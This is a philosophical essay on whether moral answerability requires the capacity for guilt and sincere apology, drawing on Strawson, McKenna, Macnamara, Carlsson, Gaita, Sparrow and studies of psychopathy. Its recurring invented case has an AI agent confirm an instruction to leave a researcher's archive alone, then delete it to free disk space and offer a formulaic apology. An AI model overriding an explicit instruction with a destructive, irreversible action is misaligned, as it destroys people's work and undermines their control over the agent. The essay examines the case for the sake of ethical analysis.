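# Guilt, Remorse and Apology as Conditions of Moral Answerability, in People and in AI

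## What blame asks of the person blamed

Moral responsibility is the relation between an agent and an act that makes it appropriate to praise or blame the agent for it. A toddler or a frayed cable can cause a fire without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes being responsible, which depends on the powers an agent has and uses, from holding someone responsible, which is a way of responding to that agent.

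Many philosophers hold a communicative account of blame. On this view, a person who blames addresses a message or a demand to the wrongdoer and seeks a reply, usually that the wrongdoer recognise the wrong, feel guilty about it and apologise. If blame is a demand for all three, then an agent that cannot feel guilt, or cannot mean an apology, may be unable to answer for what it does. This problem first arose about people, but it now applies to AI systems too, since some act on their own and produce fluent apologies afterwards.

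### The deleted archive

In an invented case, Ruth and Colin work in the same research group and share a server. It holds an archive of interviews that Ruth spent six years recording, and some of the recordings exist nowhere else. Colin needs disk space. Ruth tells him plainly to leave the archive alone, and he agrees, but that evening he deletes it. When Ruth finds out, she tells him she is furious and stops giving him access to her files. The next day he writes to her: "You told me not to touch the archive and I deleted it. That was wrong, and I am sorry. I will do what I can to get the recordings back."

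The same case could involve an AI agent instead of Colin. The agent is a program that plans and carries out tasks on the server without a person approving each step. Ruth gives it the same instruction, which it confirms. It then deletes the archive to free up space. When she confronts it, it produces Colin's three sentences word for word.

The loss and the message on Ruth's screen are the same in both cases. Yet she seems to have got something from Colin that she did not get from the program. To say what that is, we need an account of what she was asking for when she blamed him.

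### Strawson and the demand for goodwill

Most current accounts go back to a lecture by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson asked whether blame could still be justified if determinism, the thesis that prior causes fix everything that happens, were true. Some philosophers had defended blame as useful. Moritz Schlick, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, held in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is to ask where to apply a motive so that punishment or reward will work. On Schlick's view, the AI agent is as suitable a target for blame as Colin if a reprimand changes what it does next.

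Strawson started from how people feel in their dealings with one another, rather than from usefulness, which he thought was "not even the right sort of basis" for blame as people understand it. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but you will not resent them in the same way. People care a great deal about the attitudes others show them. Strawson called responses to those attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, "reactive attitudes", and he argued that they rest on a demand for some degree of goodwill or regard.

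The same demand involves different attitudes for people in different positions. Ruth, whom Colin has wronged, feels resentment. Others in the group may feel indignation on her behalf. If Colin accepts the demand, he will have what Strawson called a self-reactive attitude, such as a sense of obligation, guilt, remorse or shame. Strawson thought that human nature connects these attitudes, so that anyone who fully had one kind without a trace of the others would be either a moral idiot or a saint.

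Colin could escape Ruth's resentment in two different ways. He might have an excuse, for example that he mistook the folder or that someone had switched the labels. An excuse shows that he did not lack regard for Ruth, and it leaves him a full party to the relationship. But if Ruth learns that he was delusional at the time, she will probably stop making the demand of him, at least for a while, and take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing him as someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps just avoid. She can still pity him, fear him or even fight him, but in Strawson's words she "cannot quarrel with him".

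Strawson listed anyone "wholly impervious to the self-reactive attitudes", which include guilt, among the agents who tend to bring out the objective attitude. He wrote that people do not see such an agent as morally responsible. So the idea that answering for a wrong requires guilt was already present in 1962. But Strawson was mostly describing how people come to see such an agent, which leaves open whether they are right.

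Strawson also made two concessions that matter for hard cases. The first is that young children are only partly inside the practice. Their parents treat them partly as subjects for training and partly as people who can already owe and expect regard, and the mixture shifts as they grow. The second is that an offender who accepts punishment as his due need not always feel "remorseful pangs". For Strawson, a whole range of attitudes and feelings counts, including both the pangs and the readiness to accept punishment.

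### Responsibility as a conversation

Strawson said little about how blame and the answer to it fit together. The philosopher Michael McKenna offered a model in *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012). He argued that actions have meaning somewhat as speech does. This "agent meaning", as he called it, depends on the quality of will behind the act, or how much regard the agent had for other people and for moral considerations. Colin had agreed to leave the archive alone and then deleted it to free disk space, so Ruth can reasonably take his act to mean that he cared very little about her six years of work.

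In *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value* (2019), McKenna sets out the exchange in three stages. In the first, Moral Contribution, the agent does something that makes him seem blameworthy, as when Colin deletes the archive. In the second, Moral Address, someone directs resentment or indignation at him. Ruth confronts Colin partly in words and partly by shutting him out of her files, which has meaning only because the two of them normally share things. In the third, Moral Account, Colin replies. He could apologize, offer an excuse, argue that the server was about to fail and he had no choice, or admit what he did and tell her that he would do it again.

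What happens next depends on the reply. McKenna places punishment at this stage, as a response to both the account and the original act, so the head of the group might suspend Colin's access for longer if he shrugs. Amends and forgiveness also belong here. Colin might spend his weekends working with recovery software, and Ruth might forgive him. Strawson's analysis of forgiveness fits the model. To ask for forgiveness is partly to acknowledge that one's act showed an attitude the other person could properly resent, and partly to repudiate that attitude for the future. To forgive is to accept the repudiation and give up the resentment. Forgiveness of this kind requires an attitude for the wrongdoer to disown. Ruth knows roughly what Colin's attitude was, but it is unclear whether the program had one.

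McKenna explains that blame hurts because it sets back three interests: the ability to get on with others in the ordinary way, the freedom to run one's life without having to explain oneself, and emotional stability. Colin eats lunch alone, has to answer Ruth's messages, and sleeps badly. McKenna insists that Ruth need not intend any of this. Someone who punishes intends harm, but someone who blames may want only to engage the other person and get an answer.

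McKenna thinks that being responsible, like taking part in a conversation, requires understanding what other people say back. In a review of McKenna's book titled *Michael McKenna, Conversation and Responsibility*, Cogley (2013) retells his example of Lennie, the powerful and intellectually disabled farmhand in Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*. Lennie strokes a woman's hair and cannot understand why she is frightened and screams. He acts badly, but it would be wrong to resent him, because he does not grasp what his act means to her. Russell (2017), in another review with the same title, explains that on McKenna's model, an agent who lacks the ability for any one of the dialogue's three stages cannot take part in it. The model therefore requires competence, but whether competence requires guilt is a question that needs further argument.

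Russell also objects that a person can be entirely justified in blaming someone and still express the blame in a way that does the dialogue no good, so the reasons for blaming can differ from the reasons for voicing blame. The objection is stronger when the blame is private. If Ruth seethes for a month and never says a word to Colin, she surely blames him, but it is hard to see what reply she is seeking. McKenna answers that private blame makes sense only against a background of public blame. That seems plausible as an account of how people come to understand blame, but less so as an account of what each instance must involve. If blame involves a demand for a reply only when someone voices it, then an agent that cannot reply properly is a poor partner in conversation but may still be blameworthy.

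### Attributability, accountability and answerability

The word "responsible" can describe more than one relation, and some disputes about machines are really about which one is meant. In "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability. In Levy's summary of Watson, an act is attributable to someone if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is accountable for the act if others can fairly sanction her for it. Here, accountability means the kind of responsibility that makes an agent an appropriate target of blame that demands a response.

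Suppose Colin has always been careless with other people's work. Ruth can then judge that the deletion is typical of him without asking him for anything. That judgment concerns attributability. When she demands that he answer for what he did, she is treating him as accountable. Someone might also judge that the deletion was typical of the AI agent, because the system regularly gives free disk space more weight than instructions. Even if that is a fair description of the system's aims, it does not follow that Ruth can demand a reply from it.

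In *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), David Shoemaker divides responsibility into three kinds. He starts from people about whom others feel ambivalent, such as those with dementia, depression or psychopathy, and argues that they are responsible in some ways and not in others. According to a review of the book, he ties attributability to the quality of a person's character, answerability to the quality of her judgment, and accountability to the quality of her regard for others. Other philosophers reject such divisions and argue that a single notion of responsibility underlies all the kinds.

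This report uses "answerability" more broadly than Shoemaker does. A moral agent is answerable, in this sense, if others can properly call on the agent to answer for a wrong and the agent is able to give that answer. This includes most of what Shoemaker would classify as accountability.

Agents other than AI systems might also be responsible in one sense but not in another. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, describes what he calls a paradox about corporations, which have the features needed to produce blameworthy actions but lack the capacities for being the target of angry blame. He resolves it by accepting that there is more than one kind of responsibility.

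### Guilt and its neighbours

Several painful feelings can follow a harm, and they differ in what they are about and in what they lead people to do.

Regret is the wish that things had gone differently. Anyone can regret the loss of the archive, including a historian in another city who had hoped to use the recordings, and they need not do anything about it. Only the person who caused the harm can feel agent-regret, a term from Bernard Williams, and they can feel it without being at fault. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) recounts Williams's example of a sober, attentive truck driver who kills a child who has darted out in front of him. People expect the driver to feel something like self-reproach, although he did nothing wrong. If Colin had run a routine command with Ruth's approval and a hidden fault had wiped the archive, he would probably feel a milder version. He would want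 to help and to tell Ruth how awful he felt, even though he had no wrong to confess.

Guilt, as distinct from legal guilt, is the painful feeling of having done wrong, and it usually brings an urge to repair. A person can feel a good deal of it while thinking mostly about his own record. Remorse is guilt directed at the person wronged and at what was done to them. Colin feels guilt when he thinks that he broke his word and destroyed someone's work. If his thoughts stay on Ruth and her six years of work, he feels remorse and wants to put things right for her in particular.

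Shame concerns the whole self. The standard way to distinguish it from guilt goes back to the psychologist Lewis and depends on which word is stressed. In the version given in *The Influence of Negative Feedback and Social Rank on Feelings of Shame*, a person who feels guilt thinks "I did *that* wrong", and a person who feels shame thinks "*I* did that wrong". The psychologist June Tangney and her colleagues later elaborated the distinction, which *When style meets strategy* (2026) summarises as the contrast between thinking "I did something bad" and thinking "I am a bad person". *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* criticises the practical consequences that Tangney and Ronda Dearing drew from this. By its summary, they held that because conduct is easier to change than a self, guilt leads people to apologise and make up for the harm, while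 shame leads them to avoid others or lash out.

Later research has made the difference between guilt and shame less clear, mostly in the behaviour they lead to. *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective* (2017) reviews studies of how people feel about wrongs their own group has done to another. In these studies, both guilt and shame were associated with a willingness to make reparations, guilt directly and shame through a wish to manage the group's reputation. *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* argues that guilt can also lead to self-punishment and that shame can lead to greater effort. *The Moralizing Effect* notes that ordinary speakers do not consistently distinguish the two words. The distinction by object, with guilt about an act and shame about the self, still holds up fairly well. But an offer of repair is weaker evidence of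 guilt than Tangney's account would suggest, because Colin might make the same offer out of shame or to protect his reputation.

### The claim to be tested

The claim concerns what an agent is able to do, so Colin can be answerable even if he doesn't feel guilty. A defiant reply is still a reply, and people usually blame the unrepentant more. Other responses remain possible when an agent fails the test. Ruth could still take away the program's permissions, have its developers retrain it, or raise the matter with whoever gave it access to the server. But if the claim is right, she could not properly call on the program itself to answer for the wrong.

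Someone could accept one part of the claim without the other. For instance, a philosopher who thinks a sincere apology is mainly a commitment might hold that an agent could apologize sincerely without ever feeling guilt.

1. An answerable moral agent must be able to feel guilt.
2. An answerable moral agent must be able to mean an apology.

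## Three arguments that answerable agents must be capable of guilt

Philosophers have given three main arguments that an answerable moral agent must be able to feel guilt. The first starts from what people are doing when they blame someone, the second from what a blameworthy person deserves, and the third from what it takes to understand a wrong. The arguments rest on different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

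### The argument from communication

Gary Watson started the modern version of this argument in "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987). He described resentment and indignation as incipient forms of communication, which make little sense if the other person cannot understand the message. Stephen Darwall built a moral theory around a similar idea in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). He argues that to blame someone is to make a demand of them with the authority to make it. He thinks a person who resents an injury wants the wrongdoer to acknowledge it and take responsibility, which is different from wanting to get even.

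Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency* (2015), sets out the steps that these versions share. In simplified form:

1. Others can properly blame an answerable agent.
2. To blame someone is to address them in a way that calls for a response.
3. The response is remorseful acknowledgment, which includes feeling guilty.
4. It is out of place to address someone in this way if they cannot give the response.
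5. So an answerable agent must be able to feel guilt.

Macnamara compares blame to telling her children to clean their rooms. If their grandmother overhears and cleans the rooms, the children still haven't done what their mother asked. Similarly, if a technician overheard Ruth shouting at Colin and restored the archive from a forgotten backup, Ruth would be relieved but still waiting for something from Colin. Macnamara supports the fourth premise with a point about roles. A groom has to make a promise, so someone who cannot make promises cannot be a groom. She thinks the person blamed also has a role, which is to respond.

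Private blame is a problem for this argument, as it was for McKenna's model. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon accepted that expressions of blame are communication but denied that blame itself is. Macnamara answers that "communication" can mean a message as well as the act of sending it. A "No Trespassing" sign is already a message while it lies in the owner's garage. Ruth's silent resentment could be a message to Colin in the same sense, even if she never intends to send it.

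Macnamara explains what makes resentment a message by borrowing an account of functions from the philosophy of biology. On this account, an effect is a thing's function if earlier things of that kind often had the effect and this helps explain why such things still exist. The function of hearts is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and kept their owners alive to have offspring. She suggests that resentment has often made wrongdoers feel guilty, which led them to apologise and make amends. This held together the communities in which people learn to care about morality and so to feel resentment. Her story is plausible but speculative. She admits that researchers have little evidence on whether resentful faces make people feel guilty, and she relies instead on common experience and on findings about simpler emotions, for instance that frightened faces frighten others.

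### Guilt, or only acknowledgment and amends

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the response includes guilt. Suppose Colin tells Ruth that he was wrong, recovers most of the recordings, spends his own money redoing some of the rest, and never touches her files again, all without feeling anything. Has he failed to give her something she was asking for?

In *What's the Point of Blame?* (2016), Fricker examines what she calls Communicative Blame, in which a wronged person tells the wrongdoer, with feeling, that he is at fault. In her example, your neighbours promise to walk your dog while you are away, and then don't. When you confront them, you want to do more than inform them of a moral fact, and it wouldn't be enough for them to be sorry because you now refuse to water their plants. Fricker argues that the point of this kind of blame is to bring the wrongdoer to remorse, which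 she describes as a pained understanding of the wrong. This aim belongs to the type of speech act, so you may not have it in mind when you blame someone.

The philosopher Gideon Rosen makes a related point, which Carlsson quotes in *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt* (2017). If a wrongdoer responds to blame with a sincere and cheerful promise to do better, but shows no guilt, he frustrates a desire implicit in resentment. This seems right about Colin, since Ruth would probably find his cheerfulness infuriating.

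Ruth may react this way because she wants Colin to feel guilty for its own sake. But she may instead want him to take the wrong seriously, and treat guilt as evidence that he does, because people who are cheerful about what they have done usually don't care about it. If so, an agent that could show in some other way that it took the wrong seriously might give her what she wants.

Macnamara's history of resentment fits both explanations. Among humans, guilt and amends have usually come together, so resentment would have had much the same history if its function were to bring about acknowledgment and amends, with guilt as the normal human means. In a footnote, she mentions that people who blame others may want a response that requires less than moral competence. She calls this an important objection but doesn't answer it.

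Fricker's account is also compatible with properly blaming some agents who are incapable of remorse, even if remorse is the point of blame in the central case. She offers Communicative Blame as the paradigm from which other kinds derive, and says that those other kinds need not all have its features. For example, two friends who hear on the news that French lorry drivers may strike can each blame a different side without any emotion and without trying to make anyone feel remorse. Fricker thinks they are applying at second hand an accusation that the people involved could make directly, but she still counts it as blame.

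Fricker also allows that blame can work on someone who doesn't yet see what was wrong with his act. Following Bernard Williams, she calls this a "proleptic mechanism". The blamer treats the wrongdoer as if he already recognised the reason he ignored, and because he wants the blamer's respect, he may come to recognise it. Colin might think deleted files are trivial, but if he cares what Ruth thinks of him, her anger could change his mind. A person can therefore be a suitable target of Communicative Blame before he is ready to feel remorse, but he needs some concern that blame can work on, such as a wish for the other person's respect. It is doubtful whether the program on Ruth's server has such a concern.

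### Blame as judgment or protest

One can also resist the argument by denying that people who blame always call for a response. In "The Force and Fairness of Blame" (2004), Pamela Hieronymi treats resentment as a reaction to the judgment that someone has shown ill will, and holds that resentment is appropriate if that judgment is correct. In a passage that Carlsson quotes, she compares it to distrust. Being distrusted is a burden, but an untrustworthy person cannot complain that it is unfair, since others are only recognizing what he is like. On this view, Ruth's resentment can be appropriate regardless of what response Colin is able to give.

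Carlsson replies that resentment is hostile in a way that distrust is not. He uses the case of Phineas Gage, who became irreverent and antisocial after an iron rod went through his brain. If Gage made a cruel joke, he could not object to someone's accurate judgment that it showed ill will, but he could reasonably object to being scolded for it. This is a good reason to think that expressed blame needs more justification than a correct judgment, but it does not show that the extra justification must come from the target's capacity for guilt.

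Matthew Talbert and Angela Smith understand blame as a kind of protest. Talbert argues in "Moral Competence, Moral Blame, and Protest" (2012) that someone may protest to affirm her own moral standing, without hoping to change the person she blames. Smith argues in "Moral Blame and Moral Protest" (2013) that the blamer challenges a false claim that the wrongdoer's conduct implied about someone's moral status. The blamer also wants acknowledgment, but sometimes only from the rest of the moral community. For example, people today who blame the slaveholders of the American South want others to keep acknowledging what the slaveholders did, and don't hope for a reply from the slaveholders themselves.

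Macnamara answers Talbert by distinguishing emotions from acts. A person can write an angry letter to affirm her standing, but nobody decides to feel resentment for a purpose. She agrees with Smith that blame has a wider audience, and compares it to an open letter, which has one addressee although the writer means everyone to read it. However, she doubts that the desire within an emotion depends on who is available to satisfy it. Frightened people, for example, want to run even when a gorilla is charging and running would be the worst thing to do.

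The comparison with fear suggests that resentment always includes a desire for the wrongdoer's acknowledgment. It doesn't follow that resentment is inappropriate when nobody can satisfy that desire. Grieving people long to have the dead person back, which is impossible, but their grief is not a mistake.

Blaming the dead raises the same difficulty. If Colin had died on the night he deleted the archive, Ruth would still have blamed him, although he could no longer answer. Macnamara accepts that her argument implies such blame is defective in one respect. She thinks it seems appropriate to us because it correctly represents what the person did while he was alive. But if blame can be accurate when no reply is possible, her opponents can claim the same about blaming an agent that could never have replied. She could point out that Colin once had the capacity to answer, but this difference matters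 only if accuracy is not enough to make blame appropriate.

The protest view helps less with answerability than it first seems to. If Ruth protested loudly about what the program did, so that her colleagues and the program's developers would hear, she would be blaming it without needing a reply, but this would not make the program able to give one. An answerable agent is by definition able to answer for a wrong, so the guilt condition on answerability can hold even if much blame calls for no response. But the condition depends on the premise that a proper answer includes guilt, and neither Macnamara nor Fricker has ruled out that acknowledgment and amends would be enough.

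### The argument from deserved guilt

Randolph Clarke, in papers from 2013 and 2016, defended the thesis that a blameworthy person deserves to feel guilty, to the right extent and at the right time. *Moral Responsibility as Guiltworthiness* (Duggan, 2018) defends a closely related view. Carlsson goes further than Clarke and says that to be blameworthy simply is to deserve to feel guilty. Someone could use this idea to argue for the guilt condition:

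1. An answerable agent must be able to be blameworthy.
2. An agent is blameworthy for a wrong only if it deserves to feel guilty about it.
3. An agent can deserve to feel guilty only if it is able to feel guilty.
4. So an answerable agent must be able to feel guilt.

Carlsson reaches his view by rejecting the idea that blameworthy people deserve a scolding. He imagines John and Paul, who have committed equally serious crimes with no excuse. John is prone to guilt and cares what others think, so a scolding leaves him miserable. Paul is seldom bothered by guilt and shrugs off the same scolding. If they are equally blameworthy, Carlsson thinks, they deserve to suffer equally, so the scolding can't be what they deserve. Guilt is different because pain is part of what it is, so two people who feel equally guilty suffer equally. Their suffering also comes from recognising what they have done.

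This account may seem circular. Clarke believes that a person who feels guilty thinks he is blameworthy. If so, Carlsson would be explaining blameworthiness in terms of an emotion that already contains the idea. Carlsson replies that guilt involves a simpler thought, that one acted with ill will. Colin can be pained by the thought that he showed no regard for Ruth's work without having any view about blameworthiness. Whether he deserves this pain is a further moral question, and on Carlsson's account the answer determines whether he is blameworthy. Brink and Nelkin (2024) also face a charge of circularity against their own account of blame, so the problem is not limited to theories based on guilt.

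This reply implies that someone can feel guilty, have only true thoughts about what he did, and still not deserve the guilt. A small child, for example, might really have acted with ill will and yet not deserve to feel guilty. Carlsson accepts this implication, since people do tell each other things like "Yes, you did it, but you shouldn't feel bad about it." His answer to the charge seems reasonable.

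The argument for the guilt condition doesn't depend on whether Carlsson avoids the circularity, because its second premise requires only that blameworthy people deserve guilt, which Clarke also accepts. But the premise is less secure if, as Clarke holds, people deserve guilt because they are blameworthy. A philosopher who has other grounds for thinking that an agent incapable of guilt is blameworthy can then deny that this agent deserves guilt. Carlsson raises the same problem for Clarke in connection with control. A critic who thinks people can be blameworthy for things outside their control could deny that they deserve to feel guilty for them.

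Some philosophers reject the second premise. *Blame, Deserved Guilt, and Harms to Standing*, a chapter in a collection on self-blame, argues that the premise looks plausible because philosophers have focused on a narrow set of central cases, and that across a wider range of cases blame does not presuppose that its target deserves to feel guilt. The chapter also notes that Carlsson limits his thesis to blame that involves resentment, indignation and guilt, so the thesis doesn't apply to judgments of attributability.

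The third premise has less support than the others, and Carlsson doesn't argue for it. His aim was to explain why people are blameworthy only for what they control. People can deserve things they are unable to have. Beethoven surely deserved to hear the applause for his Ninth Symphony, though he was deaf by then. Carlsson also says that some agents are exempt from blame because they cannot recognise moral reasons. An agent that recognised such reasons but could not feel guilt would not be exempt on that ground.

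The best defence of the premise starts from Carlsson's view that if someone deserves to feel guilty, other people have some reason to make him feel guilty. If nobody can have a reason to bring about the impossible, then nobody deserves guilt that they cannot feel. This argument is respectable, but it depends on a disputed principle about reasons, and Beethoven's case is some evidence against applying that principle to desert.

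Portmore, in *Deserving to Suffer*, connects guilt to the victim more directly. He argues that blameworthy people owe it to those they wronged to hold themselves accountable, to show them proper regard, and to appreciate the moral significance of what they did, and that they cannot do any of these things without feeling guilty. A bankrupt still owes his creditors money he cannot pay, and an agent incapable of guilt might likewise be blameworthy but permanently unable to give its victims the answer it owes them. It would therefore not be answerable. Portmore's argument works even if an agent incapable of guilt can deserve to feel it, as long as holding oneself accountable, showing regard and appreciating a wrong really are impossible without guilt.

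### The argument from understanding

The Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita made that sort of claim about appreciating a wrong in *Good and Evil* (1991). For Gaita, remorse is a pained recognition of what one has done and of the reality of the person one has wronged. A version of the argument that fits the present question goes as follows:

1. An answerable agent must be able to understand what its wrong meant to the person it wronged.
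2. A wrongdoer can fully understand this only through remorse.
3. Remorse is a form of guilt.
4. So an answerable agent must be able to feel guilt.

Gaita imagined a remorseful murderer who asks, "My God, what have I done?" and then answers in the vocabulary of a moral theory, saying, for instance, that he has broken a social contract. The answer sounds like a parody because the murderer is horrified at having killed this particular person, and the theory leaves her out. Colin's remorse would likewise be about Ruth, and hardly at all about the rules for using the server. Gaita thought that a person discovers the seriousness of the wrong through remorse, and does not merely react to a fact he had already grasped.

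The philosopher Robert Sparrow has applied these ideas to machines in two ways. *The Turing Triage Test* (Sparrow 2004) proposes a way to tell when a computer has achieved moral standing. Sparrow imagines a hospital administrator who can save only one of two patients, then replaces one of the patients with a machine. He suggests that the machine has moral standing if the administrator still faces the same kind of dilemma. Remorse is part of what makes the original choice so terrible. We can understand someone being haunted for years by a patient she let die, but it is hard to take seriously the idea that a computer she switched off could haunt her in the same way. The test concerns what people owe to machines, because the machine is the possible victim and the remorse is a human's. It does not rule out that a machine that failed the test could understand a wrong.

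In Sparrow's later work, the machine makes the decision. *Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow 2021) uses Gaita to argue that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person and not just for anyone in a similar situation. If Colin has to choose between deleting the archive and letting an experiment fail, he is the one who must live with the choice, and he may feel remorse. Sparrow thinks an agent incapable of remorse cannot face a dilemma in this way. He also holds that the force of a moral claim depends on who makes it. In his view, people can stand behind their words because their lives show whether they understand what is at stake, and because their faces and voices help others tell serious remarks from shallow ones. He thinks machines lack both the right kind of life and the right kind of body to do this.

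The appeal to faces and bodies is the weaker part of this argument, because it bears mostly on how others could recognise remorse in a machine, and much less on whether the machine could have it. A person with total facial paralysis can be deeply remorseful, though others may find it harder to see. The point about having a life of one's own is harder to answer, since it concerns what an agent could lose by its decisions. Even so, Sparrow has elsewhere attributed the obstacle to what machines are like rather than what they are made of. In *Can machines be people*, Sparrow suggests that machines will need to be capable of much richer and subtler relationships before they can become persons.

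Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, agrees with Sparrow that ethics is too complex to take moral machines for granted, but disputes some of Sparrow's premises, uses his thought experiments to draw out different intuitions, and is cautiously optimistic. Most critics are closer to Sparrow. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) report that most of those who have considered the question think responsibility for what machines do must always rest with a human being. Not all of them base this view on remorse, so their agreement is not much evidence for Gaita's view in particular.

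The main objection to the argument is that people can understand a wrong without feeling remorse for it. Ruth's sister, who watched her travel around the country for six years to record the interviews, may understand better than anyone what the deletion meant to her, but she has no remorse to feel because she did nothing wrong. A supporter of Gaita could reply that Colin has to understand something else, which is what it is to have done this to Ruth. But Colin can know that he did it, and if he also knows everything the sister knows, it is hard to say what he fails to understand.

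Perhaps he knows the facts but hasn't taken them in. A smoker may know that smoking kills, but only take it in when a doctor finds a tumour. Macnamara similarly distinguishes judging that an act has moral importance from feeling that importance. The difference shows in what people do. Someone who knew all the facts about the archive but hadn't taken them in might offer Ruth a larger hard disk to cheer her up.

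But the feeling that comes with taking something in does not have to be guilt. For the smoker it is fear, and for Ruth's sister it is probably sorrow. Colin might grasp the weight of what he did through grief for the lost recordings and sympathy with Ruth. So the argument gives some support to the claim that an answerable agent must be able to feel something, but less to the claim that it must be able to feel guilt. And if an agent never made a mistake like the larger hard disk, a critic could ask why its understanding would need any feeling at all.

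### Unable or unwilling

All three arguments require only the capacity for guilt, so a wrongdoer who feels no remorse can still be answerable. But whether such a wrongdoer is answerable then depends heavily on whether it is unable to feel guilt or is able to but doesn't.

Talbert doubts that the difference matters so much. In a 2008 paper he considers prisoners in a Nazi concentration camp, who surely blamed the men who were murdering them. Their blame did not lose its point when the guards ignored it. A guard might conceivably have had a change of heart at the last moment, but Talbert finds it strange to suppose that the prisoners' blame was appropriate only because of this remote possibility. If their blame did not depend on that possibility, he sees no reason why blame should be inappropriate when no such possibility exists.

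Watson replied in "The Trouble with Psychopaths" (2011) that the two cases differ in kind. A Nazi or a mafioso does occasionally come back to morality, and he can because he always cared about some people and values, but withheld that concern from his victims. Someone who has never had any moral concern has nothing to come back to. Macnamara adds that the issue was never how likely blame is to succeed. She borrows an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin: a person cannot really promise a donkey a carrot, because a donkey isn't the kind of thing that can be promised anything. She thinks that blaming an agent incapable of the right response goes wrong in the same way. The camp guard, by contrast, is a suitable person to blame, but he responds badly.

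This is a coherent answer to Talbert, but it assumes that the right response includes guilt. Macnamara also concedes that a full defence would need a theory of what makes someone eligible for a role, and that she can offer only preliminary points.

In his 1987 paper, Watson had noticed an uncomfortable consequence of this distinction in the case of Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978 and then ate the hamburgers they had bought for lunch. If Harris was so cruel that no moral appeal could reach him, the argument from communication seems to exempt him from blame, while someone slightly less cruel would remain blameworthy. One can avoid this by insisting that Harris kept some capacity for remorse that he never used, but then one needs a way to find out whether he had that capacity.

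Hieronymi (2007), in *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame*, takes up Watson's puzzle about recklessness, weakness of will and compulsion. A woman takes a drink she ought not to take. She may think it is worth the risk, she may know better and give in, or she may be unable to resist. An observer who sees only that she takes the drink cannot tell which is true.

The same goes for guilt. If Colin shrugs when Ruth confronts him, she can't tell whether he is incapable of guilt or just isn't feeling any. She would have to look at the rest of his life. He may have been miserable for a week last year after letting a friend down, or he may come to her two years later, having lost work of his own, and say that he finally sees what he did. Either would be good evidence that he was capable of guilt when he shrugged. Some people, including some whom psychiatrists call psychopaths, may never have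 had such an episode. With the program, Ruth would first have to decide what would count as such an episode, since it can produce the words of a late apology as easily as it produced those of a prompt one.

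## People who feel little or no guilt

In 1981 Jack Henry Abbott, an American prisoner whom doctors had diagnosed as a psychopath, published a book of his letters. He wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". That summer, about six weeks after leaving prison, he stabbed a young waiter to death in New York. Nerantzi's *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* (2025) quotes his words about emotions at the start.

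If guilt was one of the emotions Abbott lacked, the guilt condition implies that nobody could properly call on him to answer for the killing. Many people will find that hard to accept, and some will reject the condition because of it. But Abbott may have been capable of guilt, and people who feel little guilt often lack other things as well. We therefore need to know what a person lacks before we use their case as evidence for or against the condition.

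### How psychologists diagnose psychopathy

Most researchers use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare developed. An assessor interviews the person, reads their files, and scores each of twenty items 0, 1 or 2. One item is "lack of remorse or guilt". Others, in the list that Nerantzi reproduces, include shallow affect, pathological lying, impulsivity, juvenile delinquency and many short-term marriages. The maximum score is 40, and researchers in North America usually count someone as a psychopath at 30 or above.

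A person could therefore score 0 on the remorse item and still reach 38. That is probably rare, but it means the diagnosis alone does not establish that someone feels no guilt. Neither does a score of 2 on the item, which means the assessor found no sign of remorse in the interview or the files. That is good evidence about how a person has lived but weaker evidence about what he can feel.

The cut-off is also a convention, and a score of 29 may not differ in any important way from a score of 30. Researchers disagree about whether psychopaths form a distinct class or occupy one end of a continuum. Levy (2013) accepts in *Psychopaths and blame* that if the relevant traits come in degrees, different psychopaths may deserve different amounts of blame.

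Guilt seems to vary by degree too. In *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness*, people played a Trust Game, in which one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to give back. The second players reported how guilty they would have felt if they had returned less. People who scored higher on one psychopathy questionnaire reported less guilt, with a correlation of −0.33, which accounts for about 11% of the variation in reported guilt. On a second questionnaire, the correlation was −0.09, which is compatible with no relationship. These results suggest that psychopathic traits go with somewhat less guilt, but we can learn little from them about whether anyone feels none.

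### What psychopaths know and feel

Philosophers who excuse psychopaths often rely on a 1995 study by the psychologist James Blair, who compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients in British secure hospitals. Blair described acts that hurt someone, such as hitting another child, and acts that only break a social rule, such as talking in class. He asked whether each act would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed it. As Levy explains, children as young as three usually think that a teacher's permission would make it acceptable to talk in class, but not to hit someone. The psychopaths did not reliably make this distinction.

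Blair's psychopaths tended to say that every act would remain wrong whatever anyone in authority said, as though talking in class were as serious as hitting. Nerantzi misreads this result as the opposite, writing that for psychopaths all transgressions are conventional, so that hitting a child is a matter of etiquette. Blair suspected that they wanted to seem reformed because this might help them get out. That is a reasonable guess, but if they were answering strategically, their answers are poor evidence of what they understood.

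Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to remove the incentive to condemn everything in order to look good. They gave 109 offenders a list of acts and told them that exactly half were wrong even if no rule forbade them. Total scores on the psychopathy checklist did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts, but those who scored higher on its emotional part did worse.

Levy objects that this design changed the question. Blair asked people what they thought was wrong, while the offenders in the later study could succeed by predicting what most people think is wrong. An anthropologist can predict what a community will condemn without condemning it herself. Levy is right, so the later study doesn't show that psychopaths have moral beliefs of their own, though Blair's study doesn't show that they lack them either.

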